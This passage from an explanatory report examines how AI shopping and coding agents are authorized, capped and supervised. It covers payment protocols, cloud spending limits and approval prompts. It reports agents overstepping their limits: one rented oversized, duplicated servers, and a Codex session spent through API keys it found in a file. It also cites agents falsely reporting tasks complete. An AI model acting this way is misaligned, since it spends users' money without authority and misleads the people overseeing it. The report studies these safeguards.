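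The user may have approved the connection weeks before wanting a shirt. If that approval included checkout, the token still works there. The retailer can't see the instruction not to buy, because it stays with the provider. The retailer is in much the same position as the mill that knew the café's buyer but didn't know about the twenty-sack limit.

Matching the three companies' records can identify the disputed transaction, but it doesn't show what the user permitted. Even the matching can be difficult. Luitel points out that the retailer may recognize the provider without knowing which of its agents placed the order, and that the payment service may label the same customer differently. The provider's copy of the instruction could show what the user permitted, but the retailer can't tell whether anyone changed it after the purchase. The retailer also has to consider that the customer may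 have requested the item and then regretted it.

According to Luitel, proof would require a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task. It would also require limits specific to the task, a way to connect the companies' records, a check before each action, and records that reveal later changes. The access token provides a check only of a general permission.

When an errand only involves searching, a much simpler precaution is not to log the agent in. An agent can usually find a shirt without access to an account or a saved card.

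### Why card payments expect a person

Card networks divide payments into two types, as the law firm FBT Gibbons explains. In a *cardholder-initiated transaction*, the cardholder takes part at the time of purchase. In a *merchant-initiated transaction*, a merchant charges a stored card with permission the cardholder gave earlier, as a gym does each month. The merchant has to link this charge to an original payment that the cardholder authenticated. Mastercard uses a code called a Trace ID for this, and Visa has an equivalent.

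When an agent buys a shirt because its price has dropped below $30, the payment fits neither type. The cardholder may be asleep at the time and so take no part in the payment. If the agent finds the shirt at a shop the cardholder has never used, there is no original payment to link to.

The identity check for online card payments, EMV 3-D Secure, also assumes that a person is present. The bank's system can examine up to 150 pieces of data about the device, its location and how the buyer behaves. If everything looks normal, it approves the payment without any action from the customer. An agent that runs on a provider's servers has the internet address of a data centre and doesn't type like a person, so the system requires proof that a human is there. The agent can't receive a code by text message or supply a fingerprint, so the payment times out. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy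 officer, acknowledges more broadly in *From bot to buyer* (2025) that agents often trigger the patterns that older fraud systems look for.

FBT Gibbons describes two workarounds. A merchant or payment platform can start the identity check without the cardholder, provided it links the payment to one the cardholder authenticated earlier. Corporate cards also have an exemption, which suits purchasing departments better than individual shoppers.

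Card checks may therefore block a purchase the user wants because the buyer doesn't look human. They may also allow the unwanted shirt, because the order comes from a familiar account with a saved card.

By April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, Visa's public rulebook required agent payments to use identity checks under Visa's own specifications and a special payment token in place of the card number. Mastercard's public rules didn't mention agents, although the company had separate products for them.

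### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, replaces the general permission in an access token with a *digitally signed* description of a particular purchase. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed the description and that nobody has changed it since.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes that version's three records, called the intent, cart and payment mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version from April 2026, defines two mandates, a *checkout mandate* covering what the agent may buy and a *payment mandate* covering how it may pay. Each mandate starts "open", as a set of limits, and becomes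 "closed" when the agent applies it to a particular basket.

Suppose a user wants the agent to buy a shirt for under $30 while the user is at work:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shirts and shops, and the payment mandate sets a maximum of $30. Both include an expiry time and the agent's public key, so that no other software can use them.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface has them signed.
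3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the final checkout, including the items and the total.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that checkout. Both contain the same *hash*, a short code calculated from the shop's signed checkout. If anyone changes the checkout, the code no longer matches.
5. The user's digital wallet checks the payment mandate against the user's limits. If the payment is within them, the wallet issues a payment token.
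6. The shop compares the basket with the checkout mandate and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the user is available at checkout, they approve the final basket directly and the open mandates aren't needed.

This design would have prevented some of the earlier mistakes with kettles. The payment limit applies to the final amount, so a $49 kettle with $15 delivery would fail a $50 limit. The checkout mandate also specifies quantities, so a shop that receives an order for forty kettles and a mandate for one can see that something is wrong, and would find it hard to argue later that the order looked authorized.

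AP2 also limits what each company learns. *AP2 Mandates*, a guide to using AP2 with the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, explains that the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. The spending limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment companies. A shop that doesn't process its own payments therefore doesn't need to learn that the customer would have paid $30 for a $22 shirt.

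Some limits are harder to write into a mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines only two kinds of limit for the checkout mandate, the permitted merchants and the permitted items. Someone who wants only refundable tickets would need a new kind, which AP2 allows companies to create. A shop that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as unmet, which may be inconvenient but is much safer than ignoring it. The shop can then ask the user to approve the basket personally.

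The signature on an open mandate also may not be the user's. AP2 allows either the trusted surface to sign with the user's key or the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user approves. The provider's signature is simpler to set up, but the shop then has to trust the provider's claim that the user approved. If the provider's agent bought the wrong shirt, the evidence of approval would come from a company that might be at fault. AP2 requires such providers to keep the signing key where the agent can't use it alone.

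There has been little chance to see how any of this works in practice. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Mandate*) found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they had to build their own version to study its security.

### Visa's signed visits

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, mainly helps a shop recognize whose software is visiting. Visa promised that it would help merchants distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. The protocol relies on signatures instead of the user-agent string, which is easy to copy.

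Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, developed the protocol with Visa. Two of its employees, Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that the developer registers its agent with Visa, which keeps the agent's public key in a directory. When the agent requests a page, it signs a short message that includes:

- the website and the page
- the times between which the signature is valid
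- a *nonce*, a code the agent uses only once
- a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying.

The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the agent's key and checks the signature and timestamps. It also rejects any nonce it has seen recently, so a thief can't copy a genuine request and resend it. According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol can also link the agent to an existing customer profile and provide a signature covering the payment details.

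All this is good evidence about the software, but weaker evidence that the customer gave permission. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) promises that a merchant can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act", but the agent signs with its own key. The agent that bought the unwanted shirt could truthfully have signed a message showing that it was registered with Visa and had come to pay.

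FBT Gibbons reports that the protocol rejects attempts to spend beyond the customer's limits. The message that Lohe and Allen describe doesn't include a spending limit, so the limit would have to come from elsewhere, such as the payment token. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes tokens tied to a particular agent and a vetting process for the companies that supply agents. Both measures make it harder for an unknown program to spend the customer's money, but the user had chosen the shirt-buying agent.

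Mastercard's Agent Pay identifies agents in a similar way. The company's guidance for merchants, *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, also recommends that shops with the most advanced systems test whether they reject requests outside the customer's registered intent. This is closer to AP2, which gives the shop limits to check.

### A token for one basket

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a narrower approach with their Agentic Commerce Protocol. It was already powering Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, when Visa launched its own protocol, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance*. FBT Gibbons says the OpenAI and Stripe protocol uses a Shared Payment Token that works only for one merchant and one basket total. The AI model never receives the card details.

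For a $27 shirt, the shop would receive a token that it could use to collect no more than $27. A thief couldn't spend the token at another shop. This limits the damage far better than an access token, which might let the agent place any number of orders.

But the token only authorizes a charge and contains no signed record of what the customer asked for. The shop can check that the token covers the sale, but not whether the customer said "buy it" or "don't buy it". The customer's protection therefore depends on what happens before anyone creates the token. If the customer has to confirm the shirt and the price, the purchase is much like clicking an ordinary "buy" button. If the software can obtain a token without that confirmation, the shop can receive a valid token for a purchase the customer didn't want.

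### Where AP2 would block the shirt

Suppose the user again asks for a shirt under $30 and says not to buy it. The provider handles the instruction correctly and prepares no mandate, but the agent goes to the checkout anyway. The table shows what happens if it tries different ways of paying:

| What the agent tries | What happens under AP2 |
|---|---|
| Checks out without a mandate | The shop refuses, because it must have a valid checkout mandate before it completes the sale. |
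| Signs a closed mandate with its own key | The shop and the wallet refuse, because there is no approved open mandate containing that key. |
| Asks the user to approve the purchase | The trusted surface shows the request, and the user can refuse it. |
| Reuses a mandate from another errand | The shop or the wallet refuses, unless the mandate is still valid and broad enough to cover the shirt. |
| Places an ordinary order with the card saved in the user's account | The order may go through, because the agent has avoided AP2 altogether. |

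A broad mandate left over from another errand creates the same problem as an old access token. If the user has given the agent standing permission to buy clothes from this shop, the agent can use it to buy the shirt. AP2 therefore recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the example mandates in its documentation last an hour. But someone who waits a month for a price to fall needs a permission that lasts a month, and the documentation also describes mandates as long-lived and recommends giving users a way to manage the active ones.

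Conventional checkout is a bigger loophole. If a shop doesn't accept mandates, AP2 lets the agent fall back to a conventional checkout, where a working login and a saved card may be all it needs. AP2 fully protects a user only if the agent has no other way to pay, which is a good reason to disconnect old shop accounts before relying on mandates.

AP2 blocks the shirt purchase because nobody approved it. Luitel proposes a different record, one that includes the prohibition itself. The user would approve a structured version of the request, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase, no passing purchasing power to another agent". The provider would sign it, and the retailer would check it before accepting an order. Every company's records would include a reference number for the task, and the user would receive a plain-language receipt showing that the agent had tried to check out and the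 retailer had blocked it.

With Luitel's record, the user would learn something useful from a refusal. Under AP2, by contrast, the shop returns an error to the agent, and the user might never learn that the agent had tried to buy the shirt. But even a random reference number could help companies track people across websites, so Luitel recommends that the number be short-lived and visible only to companies involved in the task. Retailers, including those that profit from the sale, would also have to take part.

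### A valid signature on the wrong instruction

These checks protect the user only if the software interprets the user's instructions correctly. Suppose it misses the words "do not buy it" and drafts an open mandate for a shirt costing up to $30. The trusted surface displays the draft accurately. The user, who expects only to be told about shirts under $30, glances at it and approves it with a fingerprint. The agent then buys a $27 shirt, and the purchase passes every check because it matches the mandate.

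In a dispute, that approval would count against the user. The original instruction would still support the user's account, but AP2 defines no field in the mandate for the user's own words. It also doesn't specify how the agent works out the task. Before the agent buys anything in the user's absence, AP2 requires it to tell the user what it thinks it should buy and get approval. The user could catch the mistake at that step, but only by reading carefully.

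AP2 uses signed mandates to address the problem of agents that misunderstand or invent things, under the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action." This is convincing for errors after the user signs, since a mandate for a blue shirt stops the agent from buying a red one, but much less so for errors in the draft mandate. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind the mandate. An accidental misreading by the agent can have the same result.

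A draft can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Goodwin's traveller, whose flight allowed an hour to clear customs and recheck bags, could have signed a mandate for that flight. The signature would prove that the traveller approved the price, the airline and the arrival time, but not that anyone had thought about customs.

Keeping the user's original words would help, and Luitel wants the provider to preserve them so that investigators can compare them with the structured version. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* reports a similar view in the payments industry, where preserving the instructions is seen as critical to validating consent later. Keeping the request could compromise privacy, because people may mention their health or family when they ask for something. A provider could reduce this risk by putting only a hash of the message in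 the mandate and revealing the message itself if there is a dispute. The hash would show whether anyone had altered the words, although people could still disagree about what they meant.

Recording exactly what a person approved would also help. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a mandate that the user signs with a passkey, a login that uses a fingerprint or face scan. The mandate lists the permitted websites and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. Each time the agent acts, the record shows whether the action was within the mandate and whether a person specifically approved it. For the shirt, the user could permit searching but not buying. A court or bank could then tell whether the user approved a $27 shirt or only a general rule. The agent could still misread the user's request when drafting the mandate.

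### Standards for proving delegation

These designs are useful only if shops, wallets and providers agree on them. Work on AP2 continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Private standards can develop quickly, but companies that sell agents and payment services have a stake in what counts as proof.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on this problem and published a draft concept paper on the identity and permissions of AI agents in February 2026. According to Luitel, the paper is about how agents can show that they have permission to act, how to trace that permission to a person, and how to keep records that others can check. NIST was still reviewing public comments in late August.

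The shirt case falls outside the work NIST proposes to do first. The paper concentrates on agents inside organizations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. NIST says it could address public-facing agents and those used by individuals later. This order is practical because a company can control both its agents and the systems they use. Consumers need a standard because their agents deal with businesses that identify customers, describe permissions and store records in different ways, but those differences also make the standard harder to write.

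Congress could direct NIST to work on the consumer problem. On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which was still a proposal when Luitel wrote about it in August. It would direct NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. The bill also covers "custodial user agents", its term for agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. These agents would generally have to record their actions in real time.

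Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems. The bill could produce a better record of what the agent did when it bought the shirt. But the retailer and the payment service could still keep records that don't connect to that one, and the user would again have to persuade them that the instruction was not to buy.

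## Limiting spending that outruns the user's attention

A $30 limit on a shirt works because the shop states the price before anyone pays. Some things an agent can buy have no final price at that point. Cloud companies charge for every hour a rented server runs, and companies that sell access to AI models charge by the *token*, which here means a short piece of text, not an access token or a payment token. In both cases an agent can commit the user's money in seconds, and the total keeps growing until someone stops it.

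People who rent servers by hand can also run up large bills, but they work slowly enough to reconsider. An agent can start five servers before a person could start one, and start five more if the first don't seem to work. Budget alerts are much slower. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, updates its budget figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that a customer's costs may pass the alert threshold before the notification goes out and may keep rising afterward.

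### How large the loss can be

If nothing caps the spending, the loss depends on how fast the agent spends and how long it takes someone to stop it:

*loss ≤ R × (D + S)*

Here *R* is the highest rate at which the agent spends, *D* is the detection delay, and *S* is the time it then takes to stop the spending. If an agent never spends more than $100 an hour, the user notices after six hours, and stopping the spending takes another half hour, the loss can't exceed $650.

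A hard cap sets a different limit:

*loss ≤ C + O*

*C* is the cap and *O* is whatever the agent commits before the cap takes effect. This limit doesn't depend on the user noticing anything, so it suits an agent that works overnight.

Stopping the agent doesn't always stop the spending. Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* describes a coding agent that put an AI model on a rented server. The server costs about $1 an hour, or $730 a month, whether or not anyone uses it, and it runs until a person remembers to shut it down. The hourly rate is low, but the user could easily take a month to notice the charges.

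### Five large servers for a hobby network

On May 9, 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 asked for help joining DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet. It described itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The volunteers told it to read the registration guide. Some were already uneasy because an index would require scanning everyone's machines, the network engineer Lan Tian recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

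According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent's operator had given it full access to AWS. The agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a connection of 22.5 gigabits per second. It added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, so that it could scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It then ran its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole arrangement. Most machines on DN42 are small, and people who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

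The operator learned what this cost about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS afterward reduced the bill to $1,894.

A bill of $6,531.30 over 24 hours is about $272 an hour. At that rate, the bill would have been about $68 if someone had received an alert and stopped the servers within 15 minutes, and about $3,270 if they had stopped them after 12 hours, the longest usual gap between AWS's budget updates. The key had an expiry date but no spending limit, so a full week at the same rate would have cost about $46,000.

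These figures assume a constant rate, which is probably wrong. Because the agent kept adding duplicates, the first 15 minutes may have cost less than $68 and each of the last hours more than $272. If so, early detection would have saved more than these figures suggest.

DN42's members may have caused some of the cost, since Lan Tian describes them trying to waste the agent's AWS traffic and trap it in pointless work. Lan Tian watched from the network's side and had to infer what the operator intended, and one member suspected a scam. But the members' hostility is itself a reason for a spending cap, because a stranger who can message an agent may be able to run up its owner's bill. InfoQ, citing Lan Tian's chat logs, reports that the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed." A better agent might have chosen a smaller server, but a spending limit would have helped with either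 agent.

### A subscription limit and a second way to pay

In July 2026, a developer who posts as dev112 on OpenAI's forum gave ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a large job of analysing images and videos. The sessions ran on a flat-rate subscription, and each had instructions to keep working until it finished its batch. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) is one person's account of what happened next, though the developer cites billing records and parts of the session's transcript.

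According to dev112, an agent in one session reached the subscription's usage limit and then wrote scripts that sent the remaining work to OpenAI's pay-per-use service. The scripts used a key from a settings file in the agent's working folder. On July 19 they made 1,917 requests, which cost roughly $453. They also used a Google key from the same file. The developer can't say how much the Google usage cost, because an ordinary product was using the same key.

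The instructions prohibited the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the pay-per-use service. The developer, dev112, had no plans to use that service and never thought to forbid it. Another company's coding agent had always stopped before spending money, and dev112 assumed that all coding agents would.

The OpenAI account had a $600 monthly spending limit and alerts at 80% and 100%, but the July bill came to $812.47. The developer doesn't allege a malfunction, since a customer can't see how the limit works, but advises treating such limits as alarms. Codex's request log didn't show the $453 because separate programs had sent the requests, which the developer found on the billing page.

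The order of events is less certain than the cost. According to dev112's line references, the code for the scripts is at the start of the saved transcript and the usage-limit message is at the end, more than 4,400 lines later, so the agent may have started using the paid service before the subscription ran out. Either way, it had a working key but no instruction to spend money. Another forum user suggested that the agent had treated access to the key as authority to spend, and dev112 agreed.

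### Bills with other causes

InfoQ discusses the DN42 bill together with a $14,000 charge that a three-person agency received for a single day, but the agency's charge came from thieves who had stolen its access keys and used them to run AI models. A spending cap would limit both kinds of loss, while clearer instructions to an agent would not stop a thief. Bills from stolen keys also don't show how often agents overspend.

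A larger bill shows how an alert can fail, though the bill had no clear connection to an agent's mistake. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) reports that a reader of the technology site The Register ran up $30,141.33 in charges for Claude models on AWS in April 2026. The reader had set an alert for unusual spending of $100 or more, but it didn't cover these models because AWS billed them through its marketplace for other companies' products. Promotional credits paid for the first $8,000 or so. AWS sent no notice when the credits ran out, and the reader's first warning was the invoice. In August, AWS (2026) announced that the alerts now cover these models automatically.

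### Faster alerts

Some companies can check spending much more often than every 8 to 12 hours. Customers of the data company Snowflake can have their budgets updated every hour, but Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025) notes that this increases the computing cost of the budget itself. The software company Jamf estimates spending from AWS's usage logs instead of waiting for the bill. According to *Tokenomics at scale*, Jamf multiplies the number of tokens each employee has used that day by the published price, and decides every 15 minutes whether to act.

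An alarm can also respond to an action instead of its cost. AWS records a server launch within minutes, but the cost may take a day to appear. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends an alarm whenever someone launches a large server. With such an alarm, the agent's operator in the DN42 case could have learned of the first five servers before the duplicates accumulated. The alarm has to cover the right actions, though, and people will soon ignore one that goes off during every normal launch.

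An alert depends on a person who sees it, understands it and can act. If an alert arrives at 3 a.m., 15 minutes after a mistake, the mistake may still go unnoticed for five hours. AWS can respond to a budget alert automatically by removing permission to create anything new. Nobody has to be awake for this to work, but the budget figures are still hours old, and servers already running keep costing money.

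### Caps and prepaid balances

Google Cloud offers caps that pause a service once its estimated cost for the month passes a set amount. The caps take effect with a delay, so they aren't strictly hard caps. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that requests already in progress will finish and that the customer pays for any spending over the cap. It suggests setting the cap slightly below the amount the customer can afford.

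The delay can be fairly short. Google's *Billing* lists a delay of up to around 10 minutes for caps on Gemini models, although it warns that long agent sessions may go further over. An agent that spent $272 an hour would spend about $45 in those 10 minutes, so a $100 cap would limit the loss to roughly $145 if nothing else were still running. The loss would be far greater with an alert that takes 12 hours.

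The other gaps are more serious. Each of Google Cloud's caps covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. A cap doesn't turn off servers or storage that are already running. It resets on the first of the month, so an agent that used up $500 on June 30 could spend another $500 on July 1. If a user lifts a cap to let one job finish, the cap stays off for the rest of the month unless the user also raises the amount. Google also sets its own monthly ceilings on Gemini spending, but these rise as a customer spends more. A new customer's $250 ceiling can increase automatically to $2,000 after $100 in payments and three days.

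A monthly cap is also too loose for a single errand. Someone who needs $600 a month for a business might expect one job to cost $5, but the cap would let that job cost the full $600. On the forum, dev112 and another user wanted a limit for each task instead. A user can get close to this by giving the task a separate account or key with its own limit. But ten tasks with a $60 limit each can still cost $600, and a task limit doesn't help if the agent finds another key.

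Prepaid balances are simpler. The customer loads $50, Google deducts costs within minutes, and the service stops when the balance reaches zero. Delays can push the balance slightly below zero, and Google then takes the difference from the next payment. The service stops for every project on the account, so a runaway experiment could also shut down a shop's customer service. Google recommends turning on automatic reloading to avoid such interruptions.

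Automatic reloading removes most of the protection of a prepaid balance. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had a balance that refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, that he looked at his phone at dinner and saw that a weekend's coding had cost $1,000. Three automatic payments totaling $329.25 also went through during dev112's incident. Google lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic reloads, which restores some of the protection.

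### Limits on purchases and on futile work

A user can also restrict what the agent can buy. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account and blocking expensive server types and unneeded AI models in that account. This prevents the spending before it happens, much as a payment token for one basket prevents purchases at other shops. The user also needs to limit quantity, because an agent that can't rent one large server may rent fifty small ones.

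Another approach is to stop the agent when it no longer makes progress. A rule might end the job if the agent has restarted the same step three times, or if the number of finished files hasn't risen for half an hour. The measure of progress must come from outside the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers worked with live agents for two weeks and found cases of uncontrolled resource use. In several cases, the agents also reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

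The table shows how each control might have worked in the DN42 and Codex incidents, taking dev112's report at face value:

| Control | DN42 servers | Codex scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert based on the bill | It could have arrived after half a day or more of spending. | The developer had alerts but found the charges on the billing page. |
| Monthly cap | A cap like Google Cloud's would have left existing servers running. | The account passed its $600 limit. |
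| Cap for each task | It would have worked if it counted the servers' future cost before launch. | It would have worked only if it applied to the keys the scripts used. |
| Prepaid balance, no reload | It would have worked only if the servers stopped when the money ran out. | It would have limited the loss at each company to about the balance. |
| Limit on what the agent can buy | A block on large servers would have prevented this setup. | A block on servers would have done nothing, but removing the keys would have worked. |
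| Alarm on the action | An alarm on server launches could have gone off within minutes. | An alarm would have had to watch use of the keys, not Codex's log. |
| Stop when progress ceases | A limit on repeated setup attempts could have stopped the duplicates. | It would probably have done nothing, because the work was progressing. |

### Many small payments

The 1,917 requests in dev112's report cost about 24 cents each. A rule requiring approval for anything over $1 would have let them all through. Similarly, a shopping agent with a $50 limit on each purchase and no overall limit can spend $900 by making twenty purchases of $45.

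A running total keeps spending within a budget only if it includes money that agents have committed but sellers haven't yet charged. Suppose $100 remains and two agents each try to spend $80. If both check the balance before either payment goes through, both payments will appear affordable, and the agents will spend $160. To prevent this, the payment system has to set aside the first $80 before it checks whether there is enough for the second payment. For a rented server, it would have to set aside the cost of the hours the server might run.

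The total spending limit also has to cover every company the agent can pay. The scripts in dev112's report could use either OpenAI or Google, so a $600 limit at each would have allowed $1,200. Neither company could have enforced a combined limit without knowing what the other had charged.

A limit on spending per hour also helps because it reduces *R* in the first formula. If an agent can spend no more than $20 an hour, a mistake that nobody notices for a day costs at most $480. An hourly limit suits steady work better than shopping, where one legitimate flight booking might cost $430.

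### Knight Capital and checks before orders

Stockbrokers had a similar problem years earlier. On August 1, 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

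Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had copied new code to seven of the software's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The day's orders activated that old code. It had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter without retesting the old code, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

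Detecting a problem early is of limited use if nobody knows how to stop it. Knight received warnings but had no mechanism to stop trading in response. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. One account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. When trading started, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the faulty code on those too.

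SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required better controls from US brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with abnormal prices or sizes, both one at a time and over short periods. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

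The rule covers several weaknesses in today's agent controls. Checking the total before each order addresses the problem of many small payments adding up, and checking for duplicates might have caught the DN42 agent's repeated deployments. The SEC also criticized Knight because its limits for some trading groups ignored outstanding orders. The same gap lets two agents each spend the same last $80.

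The rule didn't prevent Knight's loss, however, because Knight hadn't complied with it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Requiring checks is therefore not enough, and someone also has to test whether they would stop a real order.

### Why a household isn't a broker

A broker can check its orders at the point where it sends them to the market. A consumer's agent may be able to spend through a saved card, three shop accounts, a phone bill and a forgotten access key in a settings file. No single company sees all of these, so none can check the total spending.

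Orders for shares are also easier to judge than household purchases. Software can compare the price with the current market price, and once a customer's order is complete, any further purchase for it is a mistake. A second bag of cat food might be a duplicate order, or the household might have two cats. A check strict enough to catch the mistakes that matter to people would also block purchases they want.

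Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers, which have compliance staff and a regulator that can fine them. It doesn't cover companies that sell shopping agents or rent out servers, and some of these companies earn more when an agent uses more. Knight had its own money at stake, whereas a cloud company that is slow to stop a customer's runaway servers bills the customer more, even if it later agrees to reduce the charge.

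A consumer's bank can block a purchase such as a $45 kettle by refusing the card payment before the money moves. This check often comes too late for metered services, because the customer has already used the computing time when the bank sees the charge. Refusing the payment then leaves the customer with a debt.

Someone who wants an agent to use metered services can create a small version of the broker's checkpoint by opening a separate account for the task, loading only the amount they are willing to lose, and turning off automatic reloading. They also need to keep every other card and key out of the agent's reach and make sure anything the agent leaves running stops when the money runs out.

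## Deciding when the agent must stop and ask

A separate account with $50 in it limits how much money a mistake can cost, but an agent can still spend the $50 on the wrong thing or send an embarrassing email. The usual safeguard is an *approval prompt*, a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The user can then see the action before it happens, as they did when they clicked the button themselves, but reviewing it takes up some of the time they delegated the errand to save.

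### Five ways to supervise

| Method | Cost in attention | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A decision at each step, usually a trivial one | The agent waits every time, possibly all night |
| Approve a plan | One careful reading | One wait before the work starts |
| Approve only risky actions | A few decisions at unpredictable times | The agent waits at steps such as payment |
| Watch and interrupt | Constant attention | None until the user steps in |
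| Let a second AI model decide | Almost none | A brief check before each action it reviews |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, regardless of its capabilities. In practice, many agents have worked alone until they finished the task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only the finished result, but one participant said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself."

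Checking at intervals can work better than checking every step or only the end result. As a rough illustration, suppose an errand has 30 steps of 30 seconds each, and each step has a 2% chance of an error that spoils everything after it. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 45%. A user who checks only at the end may then have to repeat up to 15 minutes of work. Checking every step limits the repeated work to 30 seconds but takes 30 decisions. Checking after every ten steps takes three decisions and limits the repeated work to five minutes, provided the user notices the error.

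Zhou and colleagues built a fuller version of this calculation, which places checks where they minimize the expected total time spent confirming, finding errors, correcting them and redoing work. In a test with 48 people who each tried both methods, intermediate checks reduced total time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred them. Time is the wrong measure for a step that nobody can undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

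### Why people approve almost everything

The largest body of data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of prompts about single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

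A 97% approval rate would be fine if 97% of the actions were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But people who have correctly approved a hundred harmless commands have little reason to study the next one, so they learn to stop reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

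Many users switch permission prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that control their computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative approval prompts in 31. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever the script contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well, because people rarely report an agent that did no damage.

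### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested people's attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a second AI model decides whether to allow an action.

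The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check caught 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

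If either the person or the check could veto a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers also caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Commands that the check misses may also be hard for people to recognize.

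Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. They caught about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the most likely explanation, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late in a session.

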